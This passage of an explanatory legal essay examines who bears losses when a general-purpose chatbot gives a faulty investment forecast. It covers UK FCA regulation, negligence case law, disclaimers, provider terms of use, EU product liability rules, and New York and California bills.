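In Britain, the Treasury decides which activities need FCA authorisation, and the FCA can recommend changes. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA places general-purpose chatbots outside its remit. The user in the example therefore could not take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

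Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's conclusion about where regulation begins "deserves serious scrutiny" and describes testing it by asking several widely available models for financial advice. The wording of the law gives critics some support. Under the Regulated Activities Order 2001, advice to an investor on the merits of buying a particular investment can count as regulated advice. For FCA-authorised firms, the definition is usually narrower and requires a personal recommendation. An unauthorised chatbot provider cannot use that narrower definition, and "buy shares in this battery maker" looks like advice on the merits of a particular investment.

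The FCA's position also has support, because a company needs authorisation only if it carries on the activity by way of business. A provider whose chatbot answers questions on every subject may not be in the business of advising on investments. But that argument is weaker if the provider advertises its chatbot as a way to pick shares, or earns commission when users open an account with a broker.

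A disclaimer is unlikely to decide legal liability. In 2010, when Britain was still in the EU, European securities regulators issued guidance on a similar case. They wrote that if a firm tells a client that an investment would suit their needs, a disclaimer saying this is not advice is unlikely to change the nature of the communication.

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change consumer finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, concluded that activity-based regulation remains broadly sound but is under pressure. Regulated firms complained that they are not allowed to offer the personalised help that unregulated chatbots provide. Mills also expects referral fees and paid placement to further blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated services, because chatbot providers could earn money from recommendations without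 becoming regulated firms.

In the review, Mills recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose chatbots within three to six months, so by early January 2027 at the latest. The FCA should then choose between amending its guidance, asking the government to change the boundary, and keeping the current approach. In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to seek new powers, including direct ones under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which the Competition and Markets Authority already enforces. Mills also notes that people harmed by AI outside the FCA's remit may sometimes get compensation under consumer law, though how effective that law is can depend on the context.

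The FCA has so far preferred disclaimers. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, spoke at a Bloomberg event on 19 October 2026. Rusu (2026), in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, asked AI providers to help consumers understand the limits of financial information and advice from their models through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (also quoted in Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), Rusu added that the answer was to make the existing boundary clear, not simply to expand the FCA's remit.

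The request does not bind companies outside the FCA's remit, and the FCA set no deadline for it, according to EconoTimes. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, confirmed that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI. That position allows new guidance, which Mills considered possible without legislation, but conflicts with his suggestion that the FCA seek more powers. In Finextra's *Tisa calls on UK regulators to clamp down on AI search engines*, Phil Turnpenny, policy executive at the financial industry body TISA, calls on the FCA and the Treasury to regulate AI search tools urgently and describes the situation as a "wild west".

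Authorised firms have to do more than add a disclaimer. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage on risk warnings for mainstream investments* (2025) explains that their investment promotions must support customers' understanding and be clear, fair and not misleading. If a broker's own chatbot had made the battery forecast, the user could have complained to the firm that it broke these rules, and then gone to the ombudsman. The same disclaimer therefore protects a general-purpose provider better than it protects a broker, mainly because it can't remove the broker's duties.

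### A careless statement under English law

The user could still sue for negligence, whether or not the provider needed authorisation. English law on careless statements begins with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, so its bank asked the client's bank, Heller. Heller replied that the client was good for its ordinary business, but gave the reference "without responsibility". The client went into liquidation and Hedley Byrne lost about £17,000.

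In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, established that someone who gives information carelessly can be liable for a purely financial loss if they took responsibility for the information and the other person reasonably relied on it. Heller didn't have to pay because it had refused responsibility from the start, and the case is now the best-known example of a disclaimer that worked.

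A chatbot provider would argue that "This is information, not financial advice" does the same. Parliament has since made such notices easier to challenge. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a business to exclude liability for financial loss from negligence only where that is reasonable. For consumers, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 now applies a fairness test instead, under which a notice is not binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense.

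*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), decided when the reasonableness test still covered consumers, shows how judges might assess whether a disclaimer is reasonable. Mrs Smith bought a modest house after a surveyor working for her mortgage lender reported that it needed no essential repairs. A chimney whose support had been removed later collapsed through the roof. Both the mortgage application and the report contained disclaimers, but the House of Lords refused to let the surveyor rely on them. Lord Griffiths asked whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could reasonably have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and how bearing the loss would affect each side in practice.

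| Consideration | For the user | For the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | The user cannot negotiate the disclaimer | The user can choose another chatbot or none |
| Advice elsewhere | A £500 adviser's fee is a sixth of the £3,000 investment | The company's accounts are free to read |
| Difficulty of the task | Using the right company's accounts is easy | Nobody can reliably forecast a share price |
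| Bearing the loss | £1,500 is a lot for the user and little for the provider | If 10,000 users followed the same forecast, the bill would be £15 million |

The user's best argument is that the chatbot used the wrong accounts, because it could have avoided that mistake without knowing the future. English courts have treated forecasts this way before. In *Esso v Mardon* (1976), the oil company Esso told Philip Mardon, who was about to rent a petrol station, that it would sell 200,000 gallons a year by its third year. The council had made Esso change the layout so that drivers could not enter from the main road, but Esso had not revised its estimate. Sales were less than half the forecast, and the Court of Appeal ordered Esso to pay damages because it had prepared the forecast carelessly. Esso would not have been liable for a careful forecast that proved just as wrong.

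The user would also have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care, not just that its software made a mistake. A provider that tests its chatbot and corrects known faults may have been careful enough, even if the chatbot is still occasionally wrong about a company. A court might also decide that the provider never took responsibility for the answer. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors were not liable to investors who had bought shares after reading a company's published accounts, partly because the auditors had not audited the accounts for that purpose. The user can reply that the chatbot produced the battery answer for one person who had asked about a particular purchase.

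Business users are in a weaker position than private investors. In *Crestsign v NatWest* (2014), a small property company bought a financial product from a bank to protect itself against rising interest rates. The High Court found that the bank's salesman had recommended the product. Crestsign still lost, because the paperwork made clear that the bank was not giving advice and took no responsibility for any. The judge treated these statements as defining what the bank had agreed to do, not as excluding liability for doing it badly, so the reasonableness test did not apply. This is the closest English case to a recommendation that appears under a "not advice" disclaimer. A private investor could at least ask a court to apply the fairness test, which covers notices about the parties' rights and obligations as well as exclusions of liability.

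Even a user who wins may not recover the full £1,500. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the UK Supreme Court explained that a careless adviser pays only for losses within the purpose of its duty. A useful check is whether the loss would have happened even if the information had been correct. Here the shares fell because the battery maker's real profits were low, so the mistaken figure is closely connected with the loss. If they had fallen because a factory burned down, the user would have lost the same amount even if the chatbot's profit figure had been correct. The provider could then refuse to pay without relying on a disclaimer.

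### Error notices in American and Canadian courts

American courts have often protected publishers of financial information even without a disclaimer. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely used summary of US law, a business that carelessly supplies false information for others' business decisions can be liable to people who justifiably rely on it. But courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable to every reader. In *Gutter v. Dow Jones* (1986), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled against a Wall Street Journal reader who bought bonds after the paper wrongly listed them as paying interest. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a New York court likewise ruled against a subscriber to an online news service who blamed a misleading report for an investment loss.

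A provider would compare its chatbot to these news services. The user would answer that a newspaper, unlike the chatbot, doesn't ask how much money a reader has to invest. Whether a court accepts the provider's comparison may affect liability more than any disclaimer does.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) is the most direct evidence that a court may count error warnings in a chatbot provider's favour, though the case concerned defamation, not investment. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a full trial, for several independent reasons. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since OpenAI had warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told the journalist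 that it could not open the document. The journalist also soon found that the claim was false. The court found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and counted its warnings to users among the precautions it had taken. It also found that Walters had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by contrast, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that its answer had included a link to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should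 check one part of a company's website against another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Moffatt v. Air Canada | The battery forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The person the false answer described | The customer who relied on the answer | The customer who relied on the answer |
| Did the reader believe the answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
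| Subject of the answer | A lawsuit | The company's own fares | Another company's profits and future share price |
| What warned the reader | Error notices and warnings during the chat | A link to the correct rule | A not-advice statement, a risk warning and an error notice |
| Result | The provider won | The company lost | No decision |

Neither case binds courts in other jurisdictions, and *Moffatt* was decided by a small claims tribunal. The two decisions are compatible because Air Canada knew its own fare rules, as customers reasonably expected, while OpenAI had no special knowledge of the lawsuit. The battery forecast is closer to *Walters* in this respect, but unlike the journalist in that case, the user believed the answer and lost money by acting on it.

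Judges in such cases ask what a reasonable reader would have done, so a court could decide that a user who saw "AI can make mistakes" should have checked the company's profits, even if trials showed that hardly anyone does. The notice would then move the loss to the user without having changed the user's behaviour. But if the provider's own tests had shown that users follow forecasts just as often with the notice as without it, the user's lawyers could argue that the provider knew people would rely on the forecast anyway. No court has yet considered such evidence about a chatbot.

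The FCA's request similarly has two effects. A prominent statement that nobody will compensate users for a bad forecast would correct the common mistaken belief that someone will, but it would also give the provider better evidence that relying on the forecast was unreasonable.

### When a warning has to be specific

US securities law gives companies more protection for a specific warning than for boilerplate. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, companies can avoid liability to investors for many forecasts about their own business if they include "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the forecasts wrong. They can also avoid liability for these forecasts if investors can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. So a company can sometimes win even if its warning is inadequate, as American Express did in *Slayton v. American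 Express* (2010) after the court criticised its warning as vague.

Courts had begun to demand specific warnings before the Act. In a 1993 case about bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, a federal appeals court rejected the investors' claims because the prospectus had described the project's particular risks in detail. It added that a "vague or blanket (boilerplate) disclaimer" about risk would ordinarily not be enough.

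The Act protects companies, some people acting for them and certain underwriters, so a chatbot provider forecasting another company's shares can't use it. But a court could apply the same idea when deciding whether a user's reliance was reasonable. "AI can make mistakes" would fail such a test because it doesn't identify anything that could make the battery forecast wrong. "Chatbots sometimes use figures from the wrong company" would be much more likely to pass because it describes what happened.

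The Act also does not protect statements about the past, even when they appear beside a forecast. The chatbot's profit figure is such a statement, although its target of £9 to £10 is a forecast. A warning does not protect a company if the danger it describes as a possibility has already occurred. By analogy, a provider might get little protection from a warning that prices "may be out of date" if it knew that its chatbot had no live prices.

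### What the terms of use add to the screen

The disclaimer beneath a chatbot's answers is usually much milder than the provider's contract terms. The table compares the notices and terms that three providers used in 2025.

| Chatbot | On the screen | In the terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | Users must not treat answers as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice |
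| Gemini | "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it" | Users should not rely on the service for financial or other professional advice |
| Claude | "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." | Users may not rely on the service to buy or sell securities |

Users see an on-screen instruction to check an answer before acting on it. Anthropic's terms for Claude were much stricter. A customer who bought shares based on a forecast broke the contract, even if they had checked the forecast first. The on-screen instruction doesn't mention this restriction.

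OpenAI's general terms also limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. If an American user had lost $1,500, the limit would have left these amounts unpaid even if the user proved negligence:

Free account: $1,500 − $100 = $1,400

Account at $20 a month for a year: $1,500 − $240 = $1,260

The same terms sent most American disputes to arbitration and barred users from suing as a group. Few lawyers would take a single $1,500 claim, so these clauses may protect the provider more than any disclaimer about advice.

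Terms bind users only if they agreed to them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), a US appeals court refused to enforce terms that a website had mentioned in tiny grey type, because the customers had not clearly agreed to them. A provider that makes users click "I agree" when they open an account is in a much stronger position. A grey notice about possible errors under the text box can serve as a warning, but it doesn't limit damages because nobody clicks to accept it.

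Registered advisers in the United States can't contract out of their duties in this way. The Advisers Act voids any term that binds clients to give up its protections. Some advisers still use hedge clauses, which purport to limit their liability. In 2019 the SEC said that such a clause would rarely, if ever, be lawful in an agreement with an ordinary client if it purported to remove rights the client can't waive. The SEC is concerned that clients who believe the clause won't bring claims. In 2022 it fined the adviser Comprehensive Capital Management $50,000 over its hedge clause. If the SEC or a court treated a chatbot provider as an adviser, a clause limiting liability in the provider's terms could itself be unlawful.

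British consumers have more protection than Americans against these limits. Under the Consumer Rights Act, a company that sells a service to consumers must provide it with reasonable care and skill. The company cannot exclude that duty or limit its liability to less than the price of the service, and any higher limit must be fair. OpenAI has separate terms for users in the UK and much of Europe, where the law restricts what companies can exclude. It is still unclear whether the Act treats a paid chatbot as a service or as "digital content", which comes with different guarantees. People who use a free chatbot may have neither set of rights.

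### Why the EU's new product rules do not cover the loss

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and people can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, so a disclaimer in the terms of use would not defeat a valid claim.

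The battery investor, however, has no valid claim. The directive covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. According to its introduction, "pure economic loss" does not trigger liability by itself. This term means a financial loss that does not result from such harm, such as a fall in the value of shares. If a faulty trading app deleted the user's personal files, the cost of recovering them might qualify, but the investor's £1,500 loss would not.

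The user would also have to show that the defect was in the software and not just in the information it supplied. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader suffered a painful reaction. The new directive also states that information is not a product. A chatbot's answer could arguably be either information or part of how the software works, but investors are unlikely to settle the question because the directive doesn't cover their financial losses either way.

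In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove negligence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Investors therefore depend mainly on national law, which may favour the provider even without a disclaimer. Under the German Civil Code, for example, people who give advice are not liable for losses that result from following it unless a contract, a wrongful act or another law makes them liable. German courts sometimes infer a contract when the advice is clearly important to the recipient and the adviser has special expertise.

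### Who bears the loss

The table applies these rules to an individual who loses money on the battery shares, except where it mentions a business.

| Legal question | What the disclaimer does | How settled the law is |
|---|---|---|
| Is the provider an investment adviser in the US? | Very little, because conduct decides the matter | No court has decided this for a general-purpose chatbot |
| Is the forecast regulated advice in the UK? | Very little | The FCA's position favours providers, but no court has tested it |
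| Can a UK consumer sue for a careless statement? | It helps the provider unless the court finds it unfair | No decision about a chatbot |
| Can a UK business sue for a careless statement? | It probably shifts the loss to the business | Fairly settled for banks, untested for chatbots |
| Can a US user sue for a careless statement? | It helps the provider, which might win without it | One trial court has counted error notices, in a defamation case |
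| Does a limit on damages hold in the US? | Usually yes, if the user clearly agreed to the terms | Well settled for online contracts in general |
| Can a paid service in the UK exclude its duty of care to consumers? | No | Settled by statute, if the chatbot counts as a service |
| Does the EU's product liability law cover the loss? | Nothing, because the loss falls outside the law | Clear from the directive |

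In several rows, the user bears the loss with or without a disclaimer. The disclaimer makes the most difference where a court would otherwise find that the provider took responsibility for the answer, as it might in a long, personal conversation about one user's savings. A provider therefore gains most from a disclaimer on the answers that look most like advice.

### State bills that would remove the defence

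In 2025 New York legislators introduced Assembly Bill 222, which covers companies that use a chatbot in place of a human representative or otherwise as their agent. As introduced, the bill would prevent these companies from disclaiming liability when the chatbot gives materially misleading or incorrect information that causes a financial loss. Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot would not be enough. A company could avoid liability if it corrected the information and remedied the harm within 30 days of hearing about the problem.

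This bill would fit *Moffatt* well, since Air Canada's chatbot did the work of a customer service agent. It fits the battery forecast less well, because a general-purpose chatbot doesn't obviously replace a human representative of its provider. The user could call the profit figure incorrect, but a price target is not necessarily incorrect information just because the shares failed to reach it. The forecast may have been reasonable when the chatbot made it.

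Another New York proposal, Senate Bill 7263, would make companies liable when a chatbot gives a substantive answer that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Companies could not avoid this liability merely by telling users that they are dealing with a chatbot. However, the bill as introduced lists professions such as medicine and law, but not investment advisers. Both bills lapse at the end of 2026 unless they become law by then.

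California already has a narrower law, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026. It prevents companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI caused the harm autonomously. That would rule out part of Air Canada's defence. The law leaves other defences in place, so a provider in California could still argue that the user had read the disclaimer and should have checked the battery maker's profits.
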